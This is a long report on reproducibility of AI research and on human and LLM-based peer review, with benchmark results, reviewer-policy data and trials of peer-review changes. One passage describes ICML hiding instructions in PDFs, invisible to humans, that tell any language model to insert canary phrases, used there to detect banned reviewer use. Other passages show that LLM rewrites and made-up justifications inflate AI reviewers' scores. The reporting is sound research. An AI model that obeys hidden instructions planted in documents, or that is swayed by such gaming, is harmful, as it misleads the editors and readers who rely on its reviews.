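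Coakley and colleagues used these success rates to estimate how much of AI research others could reproduce. In 2024, 64% of papers shared code and data, and another 27% used open data without sharing code:

*0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64*

The estimate happens to equal the share of papers with code and data. It is rough because it applies rates from 22 old and famous papers to thousands of new ones. Using the low ends of both ranges gives 35%, and using the high ends gives 78%.

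Agents now make it possible to try to reproduce many more papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of the papers released with code, data and a trained model. The best rate was 27% for papers without the trained model and 15% for papers without code.

These figures are probably better evidence about the agents than about the papers. In their failed attempts, the agents used only 29% of the available computing time on average. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. None of the four ran on the strongest models of 2026.

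A larger effort covered 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), reports that 1,221 volunteers and their coding agents fully reproduced 266 of the papers, or 12%. They contested or claimed to disprove at least one finding in 23% of the papers. But separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some of the supposed refutations were wrong. Dong and colleagues report that the agent behind one of these had compared running times in different units.

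No study of this size seems to report results for medical or driving papers separately.

### Five Parkinson's papers

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce five papers on diagnosing Parkinson's disease, one for each common type of data. In the handwriting study, people traced spirals and winding lines called meanders. The table gives the results for models trained on 75% of the drawings.

| Data | Authors shared code | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the rerun |
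|---|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Handwriting, spirals | Yes | 89.5% | 84.0% |
| Handwriting, meanders | Yes | 92.2% | 79.4% |
| Walking | Yes | 95.2% | 87.1% |
| EEG | No | 98.0% | 62.4% |
| MRI brain scans | No | 90.4% | 56.7% |

The researchers who reran the five papers concluded that they could not reproduce three of them, those on walking, EEG and MRI. They let the handwriting paper pass because it used a random data split, and a different split could have produced a different score. That seems lenient, since accuracy on the handwriting paper's meanders fell by 13 points, compared with eight for the walking paper.

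The EEG result looks the most damning, but the paper came without code, so Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the model from its description. They suspect that the original team started from a model already trained on other data, or used a training technique that the paper doesn't mention. The original team might also have let test data leak into training, as many teams working with EEG have done. The rerun can't distinguish between these explanations. A competent team couldn't get near 98% from what the paper disclosed, which is a failing in itself, but this doesn't show that the 98% was wrong.

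The MRI rerun is even weaker evidence against the original. The dataset contains 47 patients and 36 healthy people, so a model that labelled everyone as sick would be right 56.6% of the time. The rebuilt model scored 56.7% and labelled most of the healthy people as sick, so it had apparently learned almost nothing. This could be because the scans contain no useful signal or because the rebuilt model had the wrong settings.

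The failure to reproduce the walking study is more informative because the study's own code was available. The original model correctly identified 87% of healthy people, but the rerun identified only 68%. In a clinic, the second model would wrongly flag nearly a third of healthy people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some settings may be missing. Even so, anyone who used the code as supplied would get a worse model than the paper describes.

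Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with about 63%. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the rate rose to about 85% when authors answered questions. Some failures therefore come from details missing from the paper that its authors can supply.

### Matching results that are still wrong

The voice study, the only perfect match among the Parkinson's papers, is also the least informative, because all 28 people in its test set had the disease. A program that always answered "Parkinson's" would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues noted that the test set contained only patients, but still counted the paper as successfully reproduced.

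Rerunning code repeats any mistake in it, including leakage. Changing a model's inputs can reveal more, as it did for the brain-scan study of suicidal thoughts and for the driving planner VAD.

Correcting a study's calculations may not be enough to support its claims. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) examines a test for models that interpret both medical images and text. Recomputing the statistics corrected three published values, but the test's instructions, images and patient group still differed from those the benchmark was supposed to use. The paper withdraws all the benchmark's claims about clinical performance and safety.

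### Logs and raw results

Training a large model again can cost more than a conference can afford. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit cheaper evidence along with the paper:

- **Logs:** the records that software keeps while a model is trained and tested. They include the amount of data, the settings, the model's error as training progressed and the final scores. Reviewers would compare them with the paper.
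- **Raw results:** the model's answer for every test case, with the correct answers and the code that calculates the score. A reviewer would run that code, without needing the model itself.

In a small trial with five experienced reviewers, checking a short scoring program took about five minutes, and checking a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. A conference could assign this check to one reviewer per paper and publish the verdict (consistent, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable) with the paper. CVPR began letting authors upload logs in 2026, but mainly to track how much computing power they use.

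With the raw results, reviewers would catch several of the problems in medical and driving papers. A reviewer who opened the voice study's file would have seen 28 patients and no healthy people. With the positions a driving planner produced, a reviewer could calculate its L2 error by both of the usual methods and compare it fairly with UniAD's. Reviewers would also find scores that contradict each other.

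Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that authors could forge the files, and that logs don't reliably reveal leakage. A model trained on data from the test patients still produces genuine results. A file of planned positions also wouldn't replace a closed-loop test.

The proposal lets authors withhold the evidence if they give a good reason, such as the data being private. Many medical teams would probably use this exemption. But a list of predictions and diagnoses under coded patient numbers reveals much less than the scans, so some hospitals might agree to release it. If the pneumonia team also listed the coded numbers of its training patients, a reviewer could check in seconds whether any of them appeared in the test set.

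## Automated reviewers and error checkers

Checking the files behind a paper takes time that few reviewers have. Language models could do some of this work, and one error checker costs less than 50 cents per paper to run. Researchers have tested such software on published papers and on papers with planted errors, and have compared it with human reviewers. These studies don't seem to include separate results for papers on medical AI, driving or aviation, so the evidence comes from machine learning in general and from other sciences.

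### Asking for a review and asking for errors

For a full review, someone gives a language model the paper and asks for a referee report, and the model writes the kind a human reviewer would. An error checker gets narrower instructions. For the pneumonia paper, these might be to recalculate every percentage, compare the number of patients in the text with the number in the tables, and list any contradictions.

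Some checkers also divide the paper into pieces. OpenAIReview, from a lab at the University of Chicago, has a model check one passage at a time. The model also receives the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol's meaning has changed from earlier in the paper. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. OpenAIReview found 71.6% of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 59.8% when the same model searched the whole paper in one pass. The gain was largest for faulty reasoning, where detection rose from 36.8% to 68.4%.

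Detailed instructions help too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* compares a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that spells out what to check. The table gives the share of planted errors each model found.

| Model | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
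| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

A model that writes a whole review has to cover the paper's importance, originality and presentation, so it may leave out a wrong digit that it detected, or it may never check the digit at all. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 short programs to test the numbers when it had the detailed instructions, but none when it had the one-sentence request and the same tools. Xi and colleagues cite a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 did poorly at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked for errors.

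Full automated reviews can miss most errors even when the software investigates a paper step by step. ProReviewer logs the paper's claims as it reads and marks each one as supported, weak or invalid. Its developers, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), tested it in *ProReviewer* and found that its reviews identified 27% of planted logical errors, compared with 21% for the best rival.

### How the planted-error tests worked

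Xi and colleagues designed FLAWS to be hard. They had language models alter papers from ICML 2025 so that one of the main claims no longer held, then discarded any error that the model could find again after planting it. Of the 9,154 errors that GPT 5 wrote, only 468 passed all the filters. Each tested model could list up to ten suspicious excerpts per paper, most serious first. GPT 5 did best, but it listed the planted error in only 39.1% of the 713 altered papers and ranked it first in 9.0%. It typically listed nine excerpts, and the score doesn't measure how many of the others pointed to real errors.

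*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 on machine learning. The errors included misquoted sources, numbers that didn't add up, wrong equations, and abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. The researchers who ran the audit had also built one of the reviewers, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and reads cited papers. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%. Skepthical's lead in astrophysics shrank to an insignificant 1.7 percentage points when GPT-5.5 received a shorter version of those instructions.

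Two freely available systems tuned for machine learning, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, found under 3% of the errors in either field. OpenReviewer-8B was trained on about 79,000 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, so it may have learned to imitate the style of reviews without learning to find errors. Both systems also use much smaller models than the commercial systems do, which could explain the result equally well.

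To measure false alarms, the audit also gave each system papers with no planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of comments were clearly false. But language models did most of the judging, and no human checked their verdicts on false alarms. Comments about mathematics went through Skepthical's own mathematics checker, which could have favoured Skepthical. Even so, the judges rejected 67% of the leading systems' comments about mathematics in the machine learning papers.

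Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set proved too easy, so Litvak began deleting important sentences as well as changing them. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the errors, but it made 512 comments, and nobody checked whether its other comments were right. Two commercial tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, found 57 and 30 errors respectively. Refine.ink cost about $50 per paper and found some errors that the other systems missed. Litvak ran the test with help from Claude, versions of which were among the systems tested.

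| Test | Altered papers | Best system | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWS (Xi and colleagues) | Machine learning | GPT 5 | 39% | Not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subjects | OpenAIReview, built by the testers' lab | 72% | Known only from users' complaints |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Astrophysics | Skepthical, built by the testers | 71% | Under 10% for most systems |
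| *Auditing AI peer reviewers* | Machine learning | GPT-5.5, with the testers' instructions | 81% | Under 10% for most systems |
| Litvak | Psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |

OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which probably find more. The percentages can't be compared with the roughly 30% that the BMJ's reviewers found, because nobody gave human reviewers the same altered papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a rare test of human reviewers at a major machine learning conference, in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4 could identify some of the flaws. The test is too narrow to give a general detection rate for human reviewers.

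### Mistakes in published AI papers

Planted errors may not resemble the ones that authors make. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 papers that NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR had published. The model first listed possible mistakes, then checked the list to remove false alarms. It looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a number in the text that didn't match a table.

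The checker flagged an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Longer files could explain part of the increase, because NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the same file as the paper. But the average also rose when Bianchi and colleagues checked only the first ten pages of each paper.

Bianchi and colleagues then examined all 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. False alarms typically came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text, which in one case lost a square root sign. Bianchi and colleagues did this expert review themselves, so an independent check would be useful.

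The experts judged 86 of the 263 mistakes to be substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. Probably fewer could affect a paper's conclusions, because confusing a reader was enough to qualify. For example, the 86 include a hundredfold overstatement of a dataset's size. A more serious mistake was an invalid step in a proof, which undermined three of one paper's four main theoretical results.

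The share of substantive mistakes may also be lower in other papers, because Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had already flagged one. Across the whole collection, the checker flagged at least one substantive mistake in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

The checker also misses mistakes. It found 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had planted in five of their own papers. If that rate and the 83% precision apply to the whole collection, the average of 4.7 flags per paper implies:

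*4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60 = 6.5 real mistakes per paper*

This is only a rough estimate, since real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. The estimate also leaves out many of the flaws that matter most for safety. Bianchi and colleagues configured the checker not to comment on experimental design, so it could flag a wrong percentage in the pneumonia paper but not the team's decision to test its model at only one hospital.

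### Human and AI reviews of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did include criticisms of study design. They took 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, 14 of them in the health sciences, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the original manuscripts. They split these reviews and the journals' human reviews into single criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own fields was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

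On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated humans, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. One reason may be that each AI reviewer could raise at most five points, while the human reviews contained nearly nine on average, including minor requests. The models may also have seen some of the published papers and reviews during training.

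About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised were ones no human reviewer had raised, which is the best argument for using them alongside people. A panel of only AI reviewers would offer less variety, because their criticisms overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers. Some of that gap may come from the limit of five points, which would push all three models towards the most obvious problems. Editors also choose human reviewers for their different expertise.

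Kim, Yoon and colleagues found 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three of them caused most of the incorrect criticisms: the models didn't know the usual methods of a subfield, lost track of details in long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerated minor issues. Poor knowledge of a subfield is also a weakness of machine learning researchers who review medical papers, so adding a language model to a panel of these researchers may not fill the gap.

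The same team released its own reviewing tool. In the team's evaluation, 95.5% of the tool's criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 57.6% for OpenAIReview, which had ranked first in its developers' test. Both results need independent confirmation because each team tested its own tool.

### Errors that every model misses

Combining several models helps, but much less than it would if they made independent mistakes. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models that they used with OpenAIReview each missed between 28% and 67% of the planted errors. If their misses were independent, all six would miss a given error with a probability of:

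*0.28 × 0.32 × 0.47 × 0.44 × 0.55 × 0.67 = 0.007*

Together they would then find more than 99% of the errors, but they found only 83.3%. Some of the errors may be hard to find even for human experts, so the gap may not come entirely from weaknesses that language models share.

Litvak's test suggests that one of those weaknesses is detecting omissions. Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the researchers' statement that they had reported all their measures and all participant exclusions. No system flagged the missing statement, though a careful reviewer would.

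Many medical papers don't report how the researchers divided the patients or handled missing values. A checker that looks for contradictions may find none in a pneumonia paper that never describes the split.

An automated reviewer's blind spots are worse for safety than ordinary carelessness because they repeat from paper to paper. Suppose 100 medical papers contain a form of data leakage that one popular model can't recognise. Human panels with a 30% chance of noticing it would catch about 30. If every journal replaced its panels with the model, all 100 papers would pass. A hospital comparing several products could then see inflated accuracy figures for all of them and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

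Authors can also run the checker before they submit a paper and fix whatever it flags. The remaining errors will mostly be ones the checker can't detect, so running it again during review would add little.

### Machine-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

Many reviewers already use language models, with or without permission. For its 2026 conference, ICLR let them do so if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. It warned that it could reject the papers of reviewers who posted very poor reviews with false claims or invented references. In its account of the process, ICLR doesn't say how many reviews its two detectors flagged.

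*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from Pangram, a detection software company, that classify 15,899 of 75,800 ICLR reviews, or 21%, as AI-generated.

ICML had more direct evidence of reviewers using language models. In 2026 it assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned the models. Other reviewers could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the research. The organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in each PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include them in the review. When the phrases appeared in a review from someone who had agreed to the ban, a person checked the case.

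*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's detection method caught 795 reviews that broke its LLM policy, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who were reviewing as a condition of submitting those papers. The method catches only careless cases, such as pasting in a model's output unchanged, so the true number of violations was almost certainly higher.

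In an anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers barred from using language models said they had used one. Among those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported a use that the rules forbade. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 reviewers and chairs responded, and they may not be typical.

ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. Scores were almost identical, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer when reviewers could use language models. The experiment doesn't show whether those reviewers found more or fewer errors.

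Reviewers now appear to repeat one another more. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. Average overlap at ICLR rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. A third reviewer still added 5.46 new problems on average, down from 6.12, so the loss so far is modest.

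For 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector had flagged as machine-written or machine-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar wording explains only part of this. When Gusev had a model rewrite old human reviews without changing their content, overlap rose by less than one percentage point. Overlap also increased among unflagged reviews, and reviewers who use language models may differ from those who don't in other ways, so the study can't show how much of the increase language models caused.

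### The case against automated reviews

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews. They say any replacement must preserve the variety of reviewers' views and prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the research.

They found that AI reviewers met neither. When they had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers, Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of them. The most common phrases in the conference's real reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers. Questions that could be asked of any paper are easy to produce and tell authors little about their own work.

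Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could game the scores by having a language model rewrite each paper using its AI review. The rewrites changed the style but not the research, and AI reviewers scored them 0.45 points higher on average. The pneumonia team could raise its score the same way while leaving the same patients in both the training and test sets. Human reviewers may reward polished writing too, but a team can test rewrites on an AI reviewer as often as it likes before submitting.

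They also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores from AI-generated reviews did. This is weaker evidence, because ICLR had told area chairs which reviews looked machine-written, and the chairs may have given those scores less weight.

The objections are strongest against AI systems that write whole reviews or give scores. They matter less for a checker that points to a particular error, because a person can read the passage and decide whether the error is real. The main drawback is the time spent on false alarms, which, along with trivial comments, were among the main complaints from OpenAIReview's users. At the rate in Bianchi and colleagues' study, a reviewer with five papers would have about 23 suspected mistakes to check, of which about four would be false alarms. At the rate in Litvak's test, the same reviewer would get more than 250 comments from GPT-5.5.

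## Changes to peer review that have been tested

Medical journals have run randomised trials of several remedies for weak reviewing that are older than language models, such as adding a statistician to the panel. These trials randomly assign papers or reviewers to the new procedure or the usual one, so a clear difference in the results can be attributed to the change. Conferences have mostly introduced changes for everyone at once or for volunteers, which makes the effects much harder to determine.

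*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) found only 22 trials of changes to peer review, and just seven had appeared since 2004. None of the trials below reports separate results for machine learning papers.

### Adding a statistician or a guideline

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested two changes together at Medicina Clínica, a Spanish medical journal. Every paper went to two clinical reviewers. The researchers randomly chose which papers also went to a statistical reviewer, and which papers' clinical reviewers received a letter with a reporting guideline. Two evaluators, who did not know which changes applied to which papers, scored each paper before and after review. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of 36 items, such as the study design and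 the description of the patients, for a total between 36 and 180.

The 115 papers started with an average score of 84.5. Papers that a statistician reviewed gained about ten points, and the others gained fewer than five. The statisticians helped most with quantitative methods and clear reporting, adding about half a point to each. The overall improvement of 5.5 points is real but modest, at less than 4% of the scale's range.

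The guideline made no clear difference. This was a weak test of guidelines, though, because the letter only suggested using one, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they did.

A later trial at the same journal gave one person, a senior statistician, the job of checking papers against reporting guidelines, in addition to the usual reviews. Papers improved moderately, according to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *Effect of using report guidelines during peer review on final manuscript quality* (2011). But authors struggled to meet high standards so late in their research. For example, a team that recruited too few patients can't fix that during peer review. The trial also can't separate the effect of the guidelines from that of an extra expert reader.

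Bruce and colleagues combined the trial results for each change. Adding a statistician improved papers by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). Using a guideline improved them by 0.19, but the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.61, so the true effect could be zero. All these trials came from one research team at one journal, and a statistician might add less at a journal whose usual reviewers know more statistics.

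*How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* reports a survey in which large majorities of the 71 editors who responded thought statistical review added considerable value beyond ordinary review. This is weaker evidence than the trials, since editors rarely see what would have happened to the same paper without a statistician.

### Reminders, templates and training

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) tested a much cheaper change, in which editorial offices emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly and asked them to request any that were missing. One of its two trials covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals, including the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, and the other covered trial protocols (study plans) at BMJ Open. Assessors then read the published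 articles without knowing which reviewers had received the email.

| Change | Papers analysed | Outcome | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a statistician (Cobo and colleagues) | 115 | Points on a scale from 36 to 180 | +5.5 (4.3 to 6.7) |
| Sending reviewers a guideline (Cobo and colleagues) | 115 | Points on the same scale | +0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| Emailing ten items, trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | Share of the ten items reported | +2.7 percentage points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
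| Emailing ten items, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | Share of the ten items reported | +0.5 percentage points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The email results are fairly convincing evidence of little or no effect, because even the top of each interval is less than one extra item out of ten. In the BMC cancer study, no reviewer checked whether authors had followed a guideline, and a reminder alone would probably not have changed the published papers much.

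Helping authors directly may not work either. In a randomised trial, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025, *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*) gave some authors templates with the relevant guideline items built in. They found no reliable evidence that these authors' papers were more complete than those of authors who were only told which guideline to use.

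*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that junior researchers with training and an online tool designed for the job detected missing information more accurately than journals' usual reviewing process. But the study did not randomise papers, and it did not measure whether authors corrected the omissions that reviewers noticed.

Training alone has not clearly improved the quality of reviewers' reports. Bruce and colleagues found this when they combined five comparisons with 616 reviewers. The training consisted of workshops, home study, discussing reviews with a senior colleague or receiving editors' ratings of their work. Cochrane questions whether such studies measured quality in a valid and reliable way. In the BMJ trial, for example, trained reviewers temporarily found more errors, but editors' ratings hardly reflected this. Trained reviewers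 also recommended rejection more often, without spending significantly longer on each paper.

### Complete reporting and sound methods

Even the successful trial of statistical review may provide little evidence that the research improved. Bruce and colleagues point out that the trial's scoring system rates how well authors describe a study, not how good the study is. Suppose a statistician asks the pneumonia team how it divided its data, and the team adds that it shuffled all the X-rays and set aside a fifth for testing. The paper would score higher, but some patients would still have X-rays in both the training and test sets.

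Two recent tools follow this division. TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items on what authors should report. PROBAST+AI covers the methods and how they could bias the results, with 16 questions about how a team built its model and 18 about how the team tested it. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) lists peer reviewers among the tool's intended users. The table paraphrases some items from both tools.

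| Item | What a reviewer checks | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, 22 | Does the paper give enough detail for others to run the model on new patients? | Nobody else can test the model |
| TRIPOD+AI, 27a | Does it explain what to do if an input is missing or of poor quality? | The model fails when a blood test is late |
| PROBAST+AI, 2.4 | Would every input be available when doctors use the model? | A sepsis model relies on treatment given later |
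| PROBAST+AI, 4.5 | Is there evidence that the team avoided data leakage when it split the data? | Patients appear in both training and test sets |
| PROBAST+AI, 4.4 | If the team rebalanced its data, did it test the model on data with the original balance? | The test makes a rare complication look common |
| PROBAST+AI, 4.7 | Did the team use suitable measures, including whether predicted risks match actual ones? | The model ranks patients well but exaggerates their risk |

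The last two faults often go together. Suppose 5% of patients develop a complication, and a team copies their records until they make up half the training data. The model then learns that the complication is ten times as common as it is. If the copying changes nothing else, the correction uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

*true odds = predicted odds × (0.05 / 0.95) / (0.50 / 0.50)*

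A predicted risk of 80% means odds of 4. Dividing by 19 corrects the odds to 0.21, or a true risk of about 17%. A reviewer could not detect this error from the AUROC, because the correction leaves the patients in the same order. The reviewer would need to see the model's calibration, which compares predicted risks with what happened to the patients.

*A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores, Machine Learning* examined ten studies of appendicitis models. Only three reported any measure of calibration, and none of the ten assessed net benefit, which weighs the patients a model helps against those it would send for unnecessary treatment.

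Reviewers also have to judge the answers in a completed checklist. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) marks item 22 of its TRIPOD+AI checklist as not applicable, because the study compares several algorithms and does not develop one for clinical use. A reviewer could accept that explanation or ask for the models anyway, so that others could check the comparison.

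*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives reviewers a more specific checklist of warning signs to look for in a paper's text. One is the use of "subjects" for the rows of a dataset, since one person may account for many rows. Another is a report of "10-fold CV" (ten rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data) that doesn't specify whether the team split the data by patient or by scan. These signs are reasons to ask for an explanation or a new analysis, but they don't prove that a result is wrong.

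Experts who use risk-of-bias tools can reach different ratings. In *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), two repeat appraisals of fertility studies matched only 59% and 68% of the original overall ratings. The repeat appraisals were stricter. After settling the differences, the researchers changed 11 of the 48 overall ratings, ten of them towards higher risk. The final ratings were 40 studies at high risk, seven unclear and one at low risk, so the disagreements hardly affected the overall result. Such disagreements would matter more when one reviewer assesses one paper.

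Reviewers are unpaid and few have time for 34 questions, so a shorter list seems more realistic. *Preliminary appraisal of machine learning–based prediction models* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2026) proposes five questions for a first look at machine learning models in papers published in or submitted to medical journals. The questions address incomplete reporting, poor performance beyond the original patients, and a lack of usable software, all of which keep models out of clinics. But no randomised trial seems to have tested these questions, TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST+AI in peer review, and the earlier trials give little reason to expect that simply sending them to reviewers will help.

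### Checklists at conferences

NeurIPS has authors complete its checklist. In 2024 the checklist had 15 questions, including whether the paper specifies its data splits and reports suitable error bars. Authors answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justified each answer.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, offered authors a GPT-4 assistant that checked their checklist answers before they submitted. For each question, the assistant read the paper and the authors' justification, then suggested improvements. Reviewers never saw its comments. Authors volunteered 234 papers and returned 78 responses to a survey afterwards. More than 70% of respondents found the assistant useful, and a similar share said they would revise their paper or checklist.

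Of the 52 authors who described problems with the assistant, 20 said it was inaccurate, the most common complaint, and another 14 said it was too strict. For example, its feedback on one paper confirmed that the paper contained no theory but still recommended stating the assumptions behind the statistical models. That would help readers but had little to do with the question, which was about proofs.

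In 40 cases, authors submitted a paper to the assistant twice, and their justifications tended to be much longer the second time. They may have improved their papers, or they may have learned to write justifications the assistant would accept. The second explanation is possible because Goldberg and colleagues showed that made-up justifications, written with AI help, could make the assistant more lenient.

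This trial can't show that the assistant improved papers. The authors who volunteered may have been unusually careful, and they might have made the same changes without it. NeurIPS could test this by offering the assistant to a random half of the volunteers. People who don't know which half used it would then compare the submitted papers.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied how authors filled in 3,214 checklists, each with 23 questions, that EMNLP 2025 published for its accepted papers. For main-track papers, it rated 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers as poor or in bad faith because they were very short or empty. About 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it.

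They also found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Some were probably right to, since a paper on grammar, for example, may carry few risks. But all these papers passed peer review, so filling in the checklist carelessly evidently did not prevent acceptance.

Authors may have a reason to avoid honest "no" answers. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier analysis of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may earn more "yes" answers, but authors could easily conclude that ticking "yes" helps. Jinnath and Zhao suggest a minimum length for explanations. This would prevent blank explanations, but authors could still write meaningless text, so someone would have to compare the answers with the paper, as with promises in rebuttals.

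### Whether open reviews are better

Publishing reviews might encourage reviewers to take more care. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) used AI to assess 4,244 reviews from ICLR 2023, which published reviews of all submissions, and NeurIPS 2022, which published mainly those of accepted papers. The ICLR reviews were about 6.5% more correct and 2.2% more complete. Reviewers at the two conferences supported their criticisms about equally well.

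The differences are small, and openness may not have caused them. The conferences had different reviewers, papers and instructions, and the public reviews from NeurIPS exclude most rejected papers. The AI may also have misjudged correctness.

Rao and colleagues also surveyed 2,385 people involved in machine learning reviewing. About half said they felt more motivated to write a good review if the conference might publish it, and 15% disagreed. About a third of reviewers feared that someone could identify them from published reviews. The survey took place before the leak of ICLR reviewers' names in November 2025.

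Medical journals have run randomised trials of a different kind of openness, in which reviewers reveal their names to authors or other reviewers. Bruce and colleagues found that this improved reports by 0.14 standard deviations, a very small effect. It also reduced the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 44%, though the results varied between trials. If 40% of anonymous reviewers would reject a paper, that reduction would lower the share to about 27%, which could be a serious problem if the paper contains a dangerous error. The finding may not apply to ICLR, where reviewers stay anonymous.

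### The case against quality signals

Some researchers want AI reviewers to check whether results are reproducible, whether authors registered their analysis in advance, and whether findings survive changes to the method. Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that these checks are poor filters for scientific quality. A false result can pass if the same data leakage inflates it each time the experiment is repeated. Sound ideas can fail, for example because the test was too small to reliably detect a real improvement.

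Hullman has a similar objection to requiring researchers to register their analyses in advance. Registration can help readers tell planned tests from later discoveries, but it could penalise exploratory work, which has driven much of the progress in machine learning. Human reviewers also seldom use the registered plans. In a study Hullman cites of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the plan.

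Once a check affects acceptance, authors will put more effort into passing it and less into things nobody measures. This problem remains even when people make the final decision, because busy reviewers may rely too heavily on what the software flags.

Hullman doesn't conclude that conferences should drop automated checks. Software can look for fake citations, missing materials and results that the authors' own code can't reproduce. A paper should pass these checks, but passing doesn't show that its conclusions are right. Hullman asks developers of other checks to state what each one is meant to reveal, how it should affect the decision and when it would mislead.

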